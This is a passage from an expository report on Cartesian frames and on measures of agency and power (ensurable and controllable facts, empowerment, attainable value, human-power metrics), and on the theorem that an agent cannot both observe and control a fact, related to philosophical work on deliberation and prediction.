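Garrabrant defines several ways to build a new agent from two others. The *sum*, C ⊕ D, is an agent that chooses which of two games to play. Its table has all the rows of both games. Each column pairs an environment state from C with one from D, so that the environment has a state for whichever game the agent picks. The outcome in a row from C depends only on the first state in the pair, and in a row from D only on the second.

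The sum is at least as strong as either of its parts. It is also the weakest such agent, because any agent that can stand in for C's agent and for D's agent can also stand in for an agent that chooses between them. So although the ordering doesn't rank Ann and Bo against each other, there is a weakest agent that is at least as strong as both.

Kumar's two lamp games refuted Garrabrant's claim that a sum controls only what one of its parts controls. With x for "the lamp is on" and y for "the lamp is off", their sum is the table below. In the column headings, the first letter is the column of game 1 and the second is the column of game 2:

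| | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **game 1, row a** | y | y | x | x |
| **game 1, row b** | x | x | x | x |
| **game 2, row a** | x | y | x | y |
| **game 2, row b** | y | y | y | y |

The second row contains only x and the last contains only y, so the agent controls {x}. One of these rows comes from each game. Garrabrant blamed his mistake on the danger of "trivial" proofs.

His post's definition of control also contains a simpler counterexample. The post calls S controllable if the agent is at least as strong as the sum of two bystanders, one with a promise of S and one with a promise of its negation. Suppose one bystander has a promise that the lamp is on and the other has a promise that it is off. Neither controls anything, but an agent that can choose which of them to be decides whether the lamp is on.

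The rule that a sum can ensure whatever at least one of its parts can has one exception, which is when a part is the frame with no rows and no columns. Each column of the sum combines a column from each frame, and this frame has none, so the sum has no columns. Any rows from the other frame then have no cells and count as ensuring everything. Garrabrant suggests not thinking of the empty table as a real frame.

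In the *product*, C & D, the environment chooses the game. The table has all the columns of both games, and each row is a pair of options, one for each game. In an example from the slides, one traveller knows that it is raining and another knows that the sun is shining. Each has two options and one column. Their product is a traveller who looks out of the window before choosing, with four rows, one for each way of pairing a choice for rain with a choice for sunshine.

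A product can ensure exactly the facts that both of its parts can ensure. The traveller in the rain can ensure the twelve facts that contain ur or nr, and the traveller in the sun can ensure the twelve that contain us or ns. They have nine facts in common, as many as the traveller at the window could ensure. Each part can ensure more than the product because its weather is already settled.

### Teams

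Only one of the two games is played in a sum or a product, so neither construction makes Ann and Bo a team. Garrabrant uses the *tensor*, C ⊗ D, for teamwork. Each of its rows is again a pair of options, but now both options take effect together.

The columns are harder to define because Ann's environment includes Bo and Bo's includes Ann, but once they form a team, neither belongs to the environment. A column of the team's table therefore consists of two functions, one from Bo's options to Ann's environment states and one from Ann's options to Bo's environment states. For every pair of options, Ann's table and Bo's table must give the same world. A column is thus a morphism from Ann's frame to the dual of Bo's.

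For the two switches, the only pair of functions that passes this test matches each member's choice to the corresponding state for the other member, so Bo's "up" is the state "Bo up" for Ann. The team's table has four rows and one column, with a different world in each row. The team can ensure fifteen facts, including six that neither Ann nor Bo can ensure alone. Four of these are the single worlds. The other two are {uu, dd}, the fact that the switches match, and its negation, so the team controls whether the switches match, though neither member does alone.

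Each way of combining Ann and Bo gives a different result:

| Agent | Ensurable | Controllable |
|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 7 | 2 |
| Bo alone | 7 | 2 |
| Product (the environment picks whose switch to set) | 5 | 0 |
| Sum (the agent picks whose switch to set) | 9 | 4 |
| Team | 15 | 14 |

Ann is weaker than the team because the team can imitate her by leaving Bo's switch up whatever she does. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, a post in Garrabrant's series, distinguishes two ways of being weaker. One is to have fewer options, as the driver without the country road does compared with the driver with it. The other is to have less refined options, as Ann does compared with the team, because her "up" leaves open whether the team does uu or ud.

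The tensor depends on how much detail the worlds contain. Suppose they record only whether the switches match. Ann's table and Bo's table are now identical:

| | other switch up | other switch down |
|---|---|---|
| **up** | match | mismatch |
| **down** | mismatch | match |

Two pairs of functions now pass the test. One is the obvious pair from before. The other turns each person's "up" into the state "other switch down" for their partner, and each "down" into "other switch up". The two tables agree under this reversal as well, so the tensor has two columns:

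| Team | obvious | reversed |
|---|---|---|
| **both up** | match | mismatch |
| **Ann up, Bo down** | mismatch | match |
| **Ann down, Bo up** | mismatch | match |
| **both down** | match | mismatch |

According to this table, the team can't ensure a match, although two people in a room with two switches can. The coarse tables don't record whether Ann's "up" and Bo's "up" are the same position, so the tensor allows for both possibilities. Garrabrant acknowledges that sums and tensors sometimes contain more environment states than expected, and he defines versions of both that can delete the spurious ones. But someone who knows how the switches work still has to identify the spurious column.

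So applying Pace's measure to each member of a group doesn't settle how much agency the group has. At the coarse level, Ann and Bo can each ensure only the trivial fact that the switches either match or don't. As a pair, they have a frame with one column and control whether the switches match, whereas a pair whose partners can't tell whether their labels agree has a frame with two columns and controls nothing.

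### What the agent gains and the environment loses

Garrabrant describes the rule that an environment can't prevent what its agent can ensure as a trade-off between a frame and its dual. With C\* for the dual and {} for the empty set, he writes it as:

Ensure(C) ∩ Prevent(C\*) = {}

If W is finite, this means that the number of facts the agent can ensure plus the number the environment can ensure is at most the total number of facts, because the environment can prevent exactly as many facts as it can ensure.

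The driver example shows how a gain for one side can be a loss for the other. Before she found the country road, the driver could ensure eight of the sixteen facts. The weather could also ensure eight, because cloud led to world 5 on either road. With the new road, she can ensure twelve, and the weather can ensure only the four that contain both 5 and 6. The four facts she gained contain 6 but not 5, and cloudy weather could previously have prevented any of them.

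According to the slides, swapping rows and columns in the tables for C and D reverses every morphism between them. So if D's agent is at least as strong as C's, then C's environment is at least as strong as D's.

Despite the limit, an agent can come to ensure more facts without its environment ensuring fewer. The blind traveller and the weather can each ensure seven facts, which leaves their total two below the limit. When the traveller looks out of the window, the traveller can ensure nine and the weather can still ensure seven. The two new facts are that the umbrella matches the weather and that it doesn't, and neither side could ensure either of them before the traveller looked. By the ordering based on morphisms, the weather does become weaker, because the agent it faces has more options, but it can still ensure everything it could before. An agent can gain a fact without its environment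 losing any only if the environment couldn't have prevented that fact beforehand.

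## Can the amount of agency be given as a number?

Pace writes of having more or less agency, as if it came in amounts. But comparing agents by their lists of ensurable facts leaves some pairs unranked, such as Ann and Bo with their two switches. Giving each agent a number would rank or tie every pair, and the obvious number to use is the length of the agent's list.

### Counting facts

The trouble with counting is that W, the set of possible worlds, can be more or less detailed. Suppose somebody tosses a coin out of the blind traveller's sight, and W records the result only when the traveller carries an umbrella in the rain. The world ur then splits in two, and the environment chooses which half occurs:

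| | rain, heads | rain, tails | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur₁ | ur₂ | us |
| **no umbrella** | nr | nr | ns |

The traveller has the same two options as before, but can now ensure eleven facts instead of seven. To see why, take any table with two rows that don't overlap. If W has w worlds and the rows contain m and n of them, the number of ensurable facts is:

2^(w−m) + 2^(w−n) − 2^(w−m−n)

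The first term counts the facts that contain the first row, since each of the other w−m worlds can be included or left out. The second term does the same for the second row, and the third removes the facts counted twice. The split raises the total from 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 to 4 + 8 − 1 = 11, while the number of controllable facts stays at two.

The number of controllable facts fails a different test, because it changes when we add a world that can't happen. Suppose we add to the original four worlds a fifth that appears in no cell of the table, such as one where the traveller carries a parasol. The controllable facts double from two to four, because "the traveller carries an umbrella" now has two versions, one that includes the parasol world and one that doesn't, which differ only about something that can't happen. The ensurable facts also double, from seven to fourteen.

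Dividing the number of facts the agent can force by the total number of facts would correct for the parasol, since 14/32 equals 7/16, but not for the coin, which raises the count while lowering the share from 44% to 34%.

Adding detail to W can also change how the counts rank people. Suppose a lamp over Ann's switch sometimes flickers when the switch is up, and W records whether it does. Neither she nor Bo can influence whether it flickers while the switch is up. Ann's rows now contain four and two of the six worlds, while Bo's contain three each, so she can ensure nineteen facts and he can ensure fifteen. If the lamp is over Bo's switch instead, the counts are reversed.

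### Coarse and refined worlds

The fifth post in Garrabrant's series, *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, examines what happens to the facts an agent can force to be true when a function p replaces each world from W in the table with a coarser world from V. If p reaches every world in V, then W is a refined version of V, and V is a coarse version of W. Each world in V then stands for a set of worlds in W. In an example from the academic paper *Cartesian Frames*, V distinguishes only whether Amy has a sandwich or spaghetti for lunch, while W also records whether she wears red or yellow socks.

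Each coarse fact T has a matching fine-grained fact S, which contains exactly the worlds that p sends into T. For Amy, if T is "sandwich", S is "sandwich with red socks or sandwich with yellow socks". *Functors and Coarse Worlds* shows that T is ensurable in the coarse frame exactly when S is ensurable in the fine one, and that the same holds for control.

A row of the coarse table lies inside T when p(a·e) is in T for every environment state e. By the choice of S, this happens exactly when a·e is in S for every e, which means the same row of the fine table lies inside S. The same proof works for rows that lie outside T, so the result also holds for preventable facts and therefore for controllable ones.

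So extra detail never changes whether an agent controls a given fact, provided both descriptions can express it. It changes the count by adding facts that only the finer description can express. Seven of the blind traveller's eleven facts include both halves of ur or neither, and these match the original seven. The other four include only one half, such as "no umbrella, or an umbrella in the rain with heads". Each is a weaker version of "no umbrella", which the traveller could already ensure.

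The result also means that if one agent can ensure everything another can in W, the same is true in every coarse version of W. The reverse can fail. When the worlds record only whether the switches match, Ann and Bo have identical lists, but when the worlds record both positions, each list contains something the other doesn't.

A coarser description can also make columns identical. In another example from the academic paper, someone may or may not ask for chocolate, and the four columns differ in which fruit is available and whether there is any chocolate. If the worlds are described only by how much the person enjoys the snack (2 for either fruit, 3 for chocolate), the kind of fruit no longer matters, so the two columns without chocolate become identical, and so do the two with it. In the theory, a table with duplicate rows or columns is equivalent to the same table with the extra copies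 removed.

### Counting options

Economists have asked a similar question about freedom of choice. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom*, starts with a finite set X of alternatives. Each non-empty subset of X is an opportunity set, or menu, from which someone might choose, and the task is to rank these menus by how much freedom they offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible axioms imply that menus must be ranked by the "naive principle of simply counting the number of available options".

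Three axioms that are strong enough for this are:

1. All menus with one option offer equal freedom.
2. A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with just one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they rank against each other.

By the first axiom, {a} and {b} rank equally. By the third, adding the same further options to both keeps them equal in rank, so swapping one option for another never changes a menu's rank. Repeated swaps can turn any menu into any other of the same size, so all menus of the same size rank equally. By the second axiom, {a, b} ranks above {a}, and by the third, it still does after adding the same further options to both. A larger menu therefore always ranks above a smaller one.

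The third axiom is the easiest to doubt. Suppose the traveller owns a blue umbrella. Adding either an identical umbrella or a raincoat raises the number of options by one, although the second umbrella offers almost nothing new.

Counting options is a further problem in frames, because a row's result depends on the column, whereas a menu contains definite results. If we count rows, the traveller who looks at the weather first has as many options as an agent who also chooses the weather. Copying a row also raises the count, even though the theory regards the tables with and without the copy as equivalent.

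### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which takes account of how strongly an agent's choices affect what happens. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the greatest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and the observation that directly follows. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, that one thing reveals about another.

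For a frame, the option can take the place of the actions and the resulting world the place of the observation. Empowerment is then the maximum, over all ways of assigning probabilities to the options, of:

H(world) − H(world | option)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about which world will result, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains once the option is known. Engineers call the maximum the capacity of a channel. Here, the sender chooses an option and the receiver sees only the resulting world, so empowerment is how much the sender can communicate per choice.

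This calculation needs a probability for each column. A frame doesn't include these probabilities, so they have to come from knowledge of the situation. The academic paper *Cartesian Frames* leaves probabilities over environment states to later work. If we treated all columns as equally likely, the result would depend on whether we had merged identical columns, which the theory allows. In the chocolate example, merging only the two columns without chocolate would raise the chance that chocolate is available from 1/2 to 2/3.

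Suppose rain and sunshine are equally likely. The bystander cannot signal anything and scores 0 bits. The blind traveller scores 1 bit, since anyone who sees the resulting world can tell whether the traveller took the umbrella. An agent who also chooses the weather can produce any of four worlds and scores 2 bits.

The traveller who looks out of the window has only 1 bit of empowerment, the same as the blind traveller. There can be up to 2 bits of uncertainty about the resulting world, but 1 bit always comes from the weather, which the traveller can't change. Looking lets the traveller match the umbrella to the weather, but it doesn't increase how much the choice affects the world. It therefore adds to the facts the traveller can ensure without raising empowerment.

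The measure in bits handles small risks better. If the meteor has a probability of 0.01, and rain and sunshine are otherwise equally likely, the traveller controls no facts but still has 0.99 bits, because the signal gets through 99% of the time.

Empowerment also counts power that depends on other people or on chance. The bank clerk can't open the safe alone, but if the manager turns the other key half the time, the clerk has 0.32 bits of empowerment. Someone facing a safe that nobody can open has none. A blind traveller who cares only about matching the umbrella to the weather can't guarantee a match or a mismatch. But if it rains 90% of the time, taking the umbrella usually produces a match, and the traveller has 0.53 bits.

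Abel and colleagues describe a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. The lever does nothing in the first room, fully controls the light in the last, and works with steadily rising probability in the rooms between. Empowerment rises gradually from room to room, but measured by what it can force, the mouse has no power over the light until it reaches the last room.

Hidden coin tosses leave empowerment unchanged, because the receiver learns nothing about the option from the coin, but leaving details out of W can lower it. If W records only whether the traveller gets wet, the blind traveller's empowerment drops from 1 bit to 0.32 bits, because a dry traveller may or may not have taken the umbrella. All details also count equally. If W records which shoe the traveller ties first, that choice adds 1 bit, as much as the choice about the umbrella.

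Looking gives the traveller something closer to what Abel and colleagues call plasticity, which measures how much an agent's observations influence its actions. A traveller who takes the umbrella only in rain has 1 bit of plasticity, and the blind traveller has none. Swapping the agent and the environment swaps plasticity and empowerment, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment.

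For a particular way of behaving, empowerment and plasticity compete. The umbrella choice contains at most 1 bit of information, which comes entirely from the weather if the weather determines the choice, and entirely from the traveller if they ignore the weather and toss a coin. Abel and colleagues prove a general limit on the sum of empowerment and plasticity over the same periods of time. They suggest that a system is an agent only if it has some of each, which would exclude a traveller who cannot see the weather.

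### Average attainable value

Alexander Turner and his co-authors, in work on power-seeking, treat power as the average value that an agent could attain over many possible goals. For a single choice, represent a goal by a function u that assigns each world a utility, a number for how good the world is by that goal. Given u, the agent picks the row with the highest expected utility. Averaging over all the goals under consideration gives:

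average over u of [max over a of Σ P(e) · u(a·e)]

Here P(e) is the probability of column e, and the sum runs over all columns. Calculating a number also requires a set of goals and a probability for each. We choose a goal at random by drawing each world's utility independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

The bystander has no choice and averages 0.5. The blind traveller picks the better of two rows, each worth the average of two random utilities. The larger of two numbers equals their mean plus half the gap between them. On average the mean is 1/2 and the gap is 7/30, so the traveller gets 1/2 + 7/60, or about 0.617. A traveller who looks first can choose the better of two worlds in each kind of weather, which gives 2/3. An agent with full control chooses the best of all four worlds, which gives 4/5.

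Unlike empowerment, this measure gives the traveller who looks a higher score than the blind one. But the scores depend on the goals. If the goals concerned only the weather, both travellers would average 0.5, the same as the bystander. Even if the subject of the goals stays the same, the scores depend on how finely the worlds are divided. When the coin splits ur and each half gets its own random utility, the blind traveller's average falls from 0.617 to 0.609, because a row that mixes more worlds is less likely to be very good.

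### The measures side by side

The figures in the next two tables are this report's own calculations from the definitions, not published results. They assume that rain and sunshine are equally likely and that utilities are independent and uniformly distributed. In the meteor row, the meteor has a probability of 0.01.

| Agent | Options | Ensurable facts | Controllable facts | Empowerment (bits) | Average attainable value |
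|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blind traveller | 2 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.617 |
| Traveller who looks first | 4 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.667 |
| The same, with the meteor | 4 | 9 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.665 |
| Full control | 4 | 15 | 14 | 2 | 0.8 |

Apart from the meteor row, no two measures rank any pair of these agents in opposite orders, though two measures produce ties. If there were no uncertainty, all the measures would rank agents identically. With one column and k options that lead to k different worlds, empowerment is log₂ k, average attainable value is k/(k+1), and the number of ensurable facts is 2^w − 2^(w−k). These all rise with k, and so does the number of controllable facts. The disagreements come from how the measures treat an option whose result depends on the environment.

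The measures can also contradict each other. The blind traveller in the place where it rains 90% of the time has 0.53 bits of empowerment but can't ensure a match. A person whose only option always produces a match has no empowerment but a longer list of ensurable facts, because the list includes a guaranteed match even when the person has no choice.

The second table shows what happens to the blind traveller's scores under changes that add no real ability:

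| Measure | Original table | Coin splits ur | Unused world added | One row copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Ensurable facts | 7 | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| Controllable facts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average attainable value | 0.617 | 0.609 | 0.617 | 0.617 |

Only empowerment passes all three tests. That is a good reason to prefer it for measuring influence, but it doesn't measure the power to force facts, because it also counts the ability to change the odds of a fact without forcing it.

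### Counting goals by how reliably one can reach them

Recent work offers a way to combine counting with probability. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose giving AI systems the aim of increasing human power without having to guess what people actually want. For this they need a number. A goal in their model is a set of states that a person might want to reach, much like a fact in a frame. The 2026 version of the theory, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measures a person's power as:

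I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals g. C(g) is the probability that the person reaches g when trying to, reduced if reaching it takes time. The exponent ζ determines how much reliability matters. If the person can choose among k goals and reach any of them with certainty, the formula gives log₂ k bits.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from seven axioms. One requires power to rise when some capability moves from a harder goal to an easier one, so ζ must be greater than 1. If a person can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 2. If the choice is between two coin tosses with four possible outcomes in all, the sum is 4 × (1/2)^ζ, which is less than 2 whenever ζ exceeds 1. Another axiom requires the power in two independent situations to add up, which is why the formula has a logarithm. Heitzig and Potham regard ζ = 2 as the natural choice.

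The formula connects two of the earlier measures. Heitzig and Potham prove that power is never less than empowerment in a single choice of this kind if each world is treated as a goal, ζ is 1, and people make no mistakes. For the bystander, the two travellers and the agent with full control, power equals empowerment, at 0, 1, 1 and 2 bits respectively.

If every fact is treated as a goal, then as ζ grows, a goal that the agent reaches with probability 0.9 contributes less and less to the sum, while one reached with certainty always contributes 1. For the same four agents, the sums are 5, 9, 10.5 and 15 at ζ = 2, and they approach 1, 7, 9 and 15, the numbers of ensurable facts, as ζ increases. Counting ensurable facts is therefore the extreme case in which only goals reached with certainty have any value.

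But the formula's result still depends on how detailed the model is. If every fact is a goal, adding the unused parasol world doubles the sum and gives the blind traveller another bit. If only single worlds are goals, the parasol makes no difference, but at ζ = 2 the coin that splits ur lowers the traveller's power by 0.19 bits. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham reject single states as goals partly because they behave badly when the model becomes more detailed. The 2026 paper warns that the choice of detail and goals could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models. Someone has to decide which differences between worlds matter, because the table doesn't determine this.

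Their measure also allows for human error, so more options can mean less power. For example, suppose a panel has a button for each goal, and a person is eleven times as likely to press the intended button as any particular wrong one. With k buttons, the person succeeds with probability 11/(k + 10). At ζ = 2 the sum is k × (11/(k + 10))², which is largest at k = 10. Going from ten buttons to twenty lowers it from about 3.0 to 2.7. Adding options can't shrink a list of ensurable facts, because the list doesn't depend on whether the person would choose the right row.

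## Can an agent control a fact that it also observes?

Garrabrant proved that if a frame has at least one column, no fact in it is both observable and controllable. For example, a traveller who looks out of the window can ensure more facts than a blind one, but still can't make it rain. The result depends on an unusual definition of observing, which concerns only the agent's options, not its eyes, instruments or beliefs.

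### Observing as having the right options

An agent observes whether S holds if it can make its choice depend on S in every possible way. For any two rows of the table, there must be a row that copies the first wherever S is true and the second wherever S is false. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* writes Obs(C) for the set of observable facts. S belongs to Obs(C) exactly when, for all a₀ and a₁ in A, there is an a in A such that for every e in E:

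a·e = a₀·e if a·e ∈ S, and a·e = a₁·e if a·e ∉ S

The condition asks whether S is true in a·e, the world that the new row itself produces. The proof below depends on this detail.

The plan "copy the umbrella row if it rains, and otherwise copy the row without an umbrella" needs a row with ur under rain and ns under sunshine. The blind traveller has no such row, so doesn't observe rain. The traveller at the window has this row and the row required for every other pair of rows, because the four rows cover every combination of choices. The observable facts for this traveller are rain, sunshine, W and the empty set, while the blind traveller observes only W and the empty set.

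Observable facts combine more easily than ensurable ones. If an agent observes S and T, it also observes "S or T". This requires that for any rows a₀ and a₁, the agent has a row that follows a₀ when at least one of S and T is true and a₁ otherwise. Because the agent observes S, it has a row a₂ that follows a₀ if S is true and a₁ if not. Because it observes T, it also has a row that follows a₀ if T is true and a₂ if not, which is the row required. The agent also observes "not S", since this only requires swapping a₀ and a₁.

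The definition is all or nothing, so one missing row can make a fact unobservable. Suppose the traveller can take the umbrella always, never, or only in rain. This traveller can react to the weather, but doesn't observe rain in Garrabrant's sense, because the row "only in sunshine" is missing. Adding rows can also make facts unobservable. A traveller whose only row is "always" observes all sixteen facts, because there is no other row to switch to. Adding "never" reduces the number to two, adding "only in rain" leaves it at two, and then adding "only in sunshine" raises it to four.

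Unlike control, observability also depends on the level of detail in W. Suppose the traveller has to open the curtains to see the weather, and W includes whether they are open. "Always" and "never" leave the curtains closed, while the two weather-dependent rows open them. A row that copied "always" in rain and "never" in sunshine would have to match the weather with the curtains closed, and no row does that. Rain is therefore unobservable, but it becomes observable again if W leaves out the curtains.

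### Why the two properties exclude each other

The proof starts with a lemma: if S is observable, every column lies wholly inside S or wholly outside it.

1. Suppose S is observable but some column e is mixed. Then one row, a₀, has a world outside S in that column, and another row, a₁, has a world inside S.
2. Because S is observable, there is a row a that copies a₀ where S is true and a₁ where S is false.
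3. If a·e is in S, then a·e equals a₀·e, which is outside S.
4. If a·e is outside S, then a·e equals a₁·e, which is inside S.
5. Both cases are contradictory, so no column can be mixed.

In a mixed column, whether S is true depends on the agent's choice. If the agent could condition its choice on S there, it could also adopt the plan "make S false if it is true, and true if it is false". That plan is contradictory, so the frame has no row for it, and better observation would not add one.

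Suppose S is controllable. One row lies inside S and another lies outside it, so any column contains a world from each and is mixed. By the lemma, S is not observable. This step requires at least one column. An agent with rows but no columns counts as both controlling and observing every fact. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* shows that this is the only exception. The table with no rows and no columns is not an exception, because an agent without rows controls nothing.

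A similar argument applies to ensurable facts. If S is ensurable, some row lies inside S, so every column contains at least one world in S. If S is also observable, every column lies wholly inside S by the lemma, so S is inevitable. Conversely, an inevitable fact is always observable, and it is ensurable provided the agent has at least one row. So facts that are ensurable but not inevitable, which seemed closest to what Pace means by "force", are never observable.

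The lemma's condition is necessary for observability but not sufficient. Every outcome in the blind traveller's rain column is in "it rains", and none in the sun column is, yet the traveller can't condition on rain. So an agent may be unable to control a fact and also unable to observe it.

Garrabrant's later definition of observability makes the exclusion easier to see. S is observable exactly when the frame is equivalent to a product of two frames, one containing only worlds in S and the other only worlds outside S. The agent of a product can ensure only what the agents of both parts can ensure. The frame of the traveller at the window is such a product, and the traveller can't ensure rain because one part has only the sun column.

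### The bystander who observes everything

The powerless bystander has one row, so all sixteen facts are observable. The agent who picks the weather along with the umbrella observes only W and the empty set. It seems backwards to say that the bystander sees everything and this agent sees nothing. The traveller threatened by the meteor is an odder case, because the traveller "observes" whether the meteor strikes, even though a strike means the traveller was never born.

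*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* defends these results by pointing out that the theory deals only with choices. Its nearest equivalent to an input is whatever an agent can condition its choice on. An agent with one option can follow every conditional plan, because each plan reduces to taking that option. An agent with full control can't condition on anything that varies, because it could always respond to the condition by making it false.

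This answer is consistent, but it makes "observable" a poor name for what a person knows. A prisoner with no choices left counts as observing the exact number of stars. Someone who can see a lamp and decides whether it is on doesn't count as observing whether it is on when making that decision. The theorem is about what can serve as an input to a choice, so any conclusion about knowledge needs a further argument.

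### Taking a fact as given

Pace's second claim begins with the idea that a person who describes what is going to happen as unchangeable has less agency. The theorem partly supports this by showing that an agent can't control a fact if it can choose between any two of its options based on that fact. For example, a traveller who plans "if it rains, I'll take the umbrella" treats the rain as settled by something other than the plan. If the traveller can make such a plan with every pair of options, the traveller has no control over whether it rains.

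The theorem compares properties of a finished table and doesn't cover how a person's attitude might change the table, so it doesn't show that treating a fact as given takes away control of it. Having more observable facts also doesn't mean having less agency overall. The traveller at the window, who can condition on the weather, can ensure more facts than the blind traveller, who can't condition on it.

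Conditioning on a fact also differs from announcing it. "If it rains, I'll take the umbrella, and otherwise I'll leave it" allows for both rain and dry weather, while "It's going to rain" rules out dry weather. Pace's wording fits the announcement better, so the theorem supports a related claim more than the one he made.

### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Philosophers have long argued over a similar idea about belief, the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. It holds that people who are deciding what to do can't also rationally predict what they will do. Wolfgang Spohn defended a version in 1977. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends two versions against Wlodek Rabinowicz's 2002 criticism. Levi's weak thesis is that a person who is choosing should regard every option as a serious possibility. His strong thesis is that the person should assign no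 probabilities to the options, beyond being certain of taking exactly one of them.

Levi's main argument uses a bet. Suppose the traveller prefers to take the umbrella, and someone offers a bet that pays 10 units of value if the traveller does so and nothing otherwise. At any price below 10, the traveller should buy the bet and take the umbrella, for a certain profit, so the fair price is 10. If fair prices measure probabilities, the traveller must be certain of taking the umbrella. By the weak thesis, leaving it behind is then no longer an option. Levi objects that principles of rational choice should sometimes rule out options, and here they would never have any to rule out, though he doesn't call this incoherent. He concludes that people shouldn't assign probabilities to the options they are choosing among.

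Rabinowicz replies that someone can be prepared to buy the bet and take the umbrella without being prepared to buy the bet considered on its own. Someone who doubts that they will take the umbrella should hesitate to pay 10 for a bet that can return at most 10. Levi answers that a traveller who can choose the combination has no room for such doubt. Considering the bet on its own would make sense only for someone who had no control over the umbrella, and that person wouldn't be deliberating about whether to take it.

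Rabinowicz also objected that the argument would seem to make a traveller who liked both options equally certain of each. Levi agrees that this would be absurd and says that no rational person would pay the full prize for both bets. That is right if the bets are offered together, but the problem returns if they are offered one at a time. Suppose taking the umbrella is worth only half a unit more to the traveller than going without. The traveller would pay up to 10 for the bet on taking it. If offered only the opposite bet, the traveller would pay up to 9.5 and then leave the umbrella at home to win. Read as probabilities, these prices are 1 and 0.95, which add up to far more than 1.

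The prices behave this way because the traveller controls the fact, so they measure what the traveller can bring about more than what the traveller expects. This seems to be a reason not to treat such prices as probabilities, and Levi accepts that his argument works only if prices and probabilities coincide. He adds that probabilities unconnected to prices would be useless in deliberation, which is a weaker claim than that nobody should have them.

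Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the thesis altogether. He argues that if it were true, people would have gaps in their probabilities whenever they deliberated, which would threaten the usual formula for conditional probability, the standard rule for learning from evidence, and decision theory. He also suggests several theoretical uses for the probabilities people assign to their own options. Katia Vavova, in a reply to Hájek, describes the thesis as the view that it isn't rational, while deliberating, to consider evidence or predictions about what one is likely to do.

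Garrabrant's theorem supports a narrow part of the thesis. The blind traveller controls whether to carry the umbrella, so this fact can't be an input to all of the traveller's choices. The traveller can't follow the plan "leave the umbrella if I am going to take it, and take it if I am going to leave it". *Does Deliberation Limit Prediction?* (Askell 2019) proposes a related limit on predicting a free agent's choice, even for a predictor with full information about the agent. But the traveller can follow the plan "take the umbrella if I am going to take it, and leave it if I am going to leave it", because choosing either row carries it out. The frame is therefore consistent with a prediction that the traveller is content to fulfil.

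The theorem also doesn't cover evidence. Suppose the traveller remembers taking the umbrella on nine of the last ten mornings. The record is already fixed, so it can be observable, and the traveller may condition on it. But frames don't contain probabilities over rows, so they can't determine whether the traveller may also put the chance of taking the umbrella today at 90%. Nor can frames serve as evidence for Levi's weak thesis, because they assume something like it by keeping every row in the table as an option the agent can freely choose.

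### From control and observation to time

People can usually observe what has already happened and control only what hasn't. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* accordingly takes the theorem as a hint of an arrow of time, with the facts an agent observes coming before the facts it controls. Garrabrant (2020), in *Time in Cartesian Frames*, the last post of the series, develops the hint with an example. Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number together. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe the second, and Yosef the third. Each can see the digits already written, so Yosef's table is:

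| Yosef | Zoe: 0 | Zoe: 1 | Zoe copies first | Zoe reverses first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0, then 0** | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| **0, then 1** | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| **0, then copy second** | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| **0, then reverse second** | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| **1, then 0** | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| **1, then 1** | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| **1, then copy second** | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
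| **1, then reverse second** | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

Yosef sees the second digit before he writes the third, but the second digit isn't observable in this table. By the lemma, it can't be, since the column where Zoe copies him contains both of its values. This happens because each row covers both of Yosef's choices, and he can't base the first on something Zoe hasn't done yet.

Garrabrant's solution is to externalize the first digit, which means moving Yosef's choice of it into the environment. We group the rows by their first digit. Each new row consists of one old row from each group, and each new column consists of a group and one of Zoe's policies. That gives sixteen rows and, once we merge identical columns, four columns, one for each way of filling in the first two digits. The rows are all the ways of making the third digit depend on the first two, so Yosef now observes the second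 digit. He has more rows than before but less control, because he no longer chooses the first digit.

Garrabrant represents a moment in time as a partition of W, a division of the worlds into groups. Two worlds belong to the same group if their histories agree up to that moment, so later moments give finer partitions. He externalizes everything up to the chosen moment, and the resulting frame describes the agent from then on. He proves that along any such sequence an agent never gains controllable facts and never loses observable ones. For Yosef, with 256 facts in all, the definitions give:

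| Moment | Ensurable | Controllable | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first digit | 207 | 162 | 2 |
| After the first digit | 81 | 16 | 16 |
| After the second digit | 81 | 16 | 16 |
| After the third digit | 1 | 0 | 256 |

By the end, Yosef can observe the world but no longer control it. Garrabrant describes time as a sort of "ritual" in which agents give up control of the world for the ability to condition on it.

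This has the uncomfortable consequence that, by Pace's measure, nobody's agency ever grows with time. Learning doesn't increase it, because the original table already includes every plan for using what the agent will learn. But this result depends on whether the possibilities an agent has ruled out still count. Garrabrant keeps all the worlds and lets time distinguish between them. He calls this view "updateless" and thinks it is better motivated than the "updateful" view, in which time eliminates worlds. On the updateful view, the traveller who sees rain deletes the sun column, and the number of ensurable facts rises from nine to twelve.

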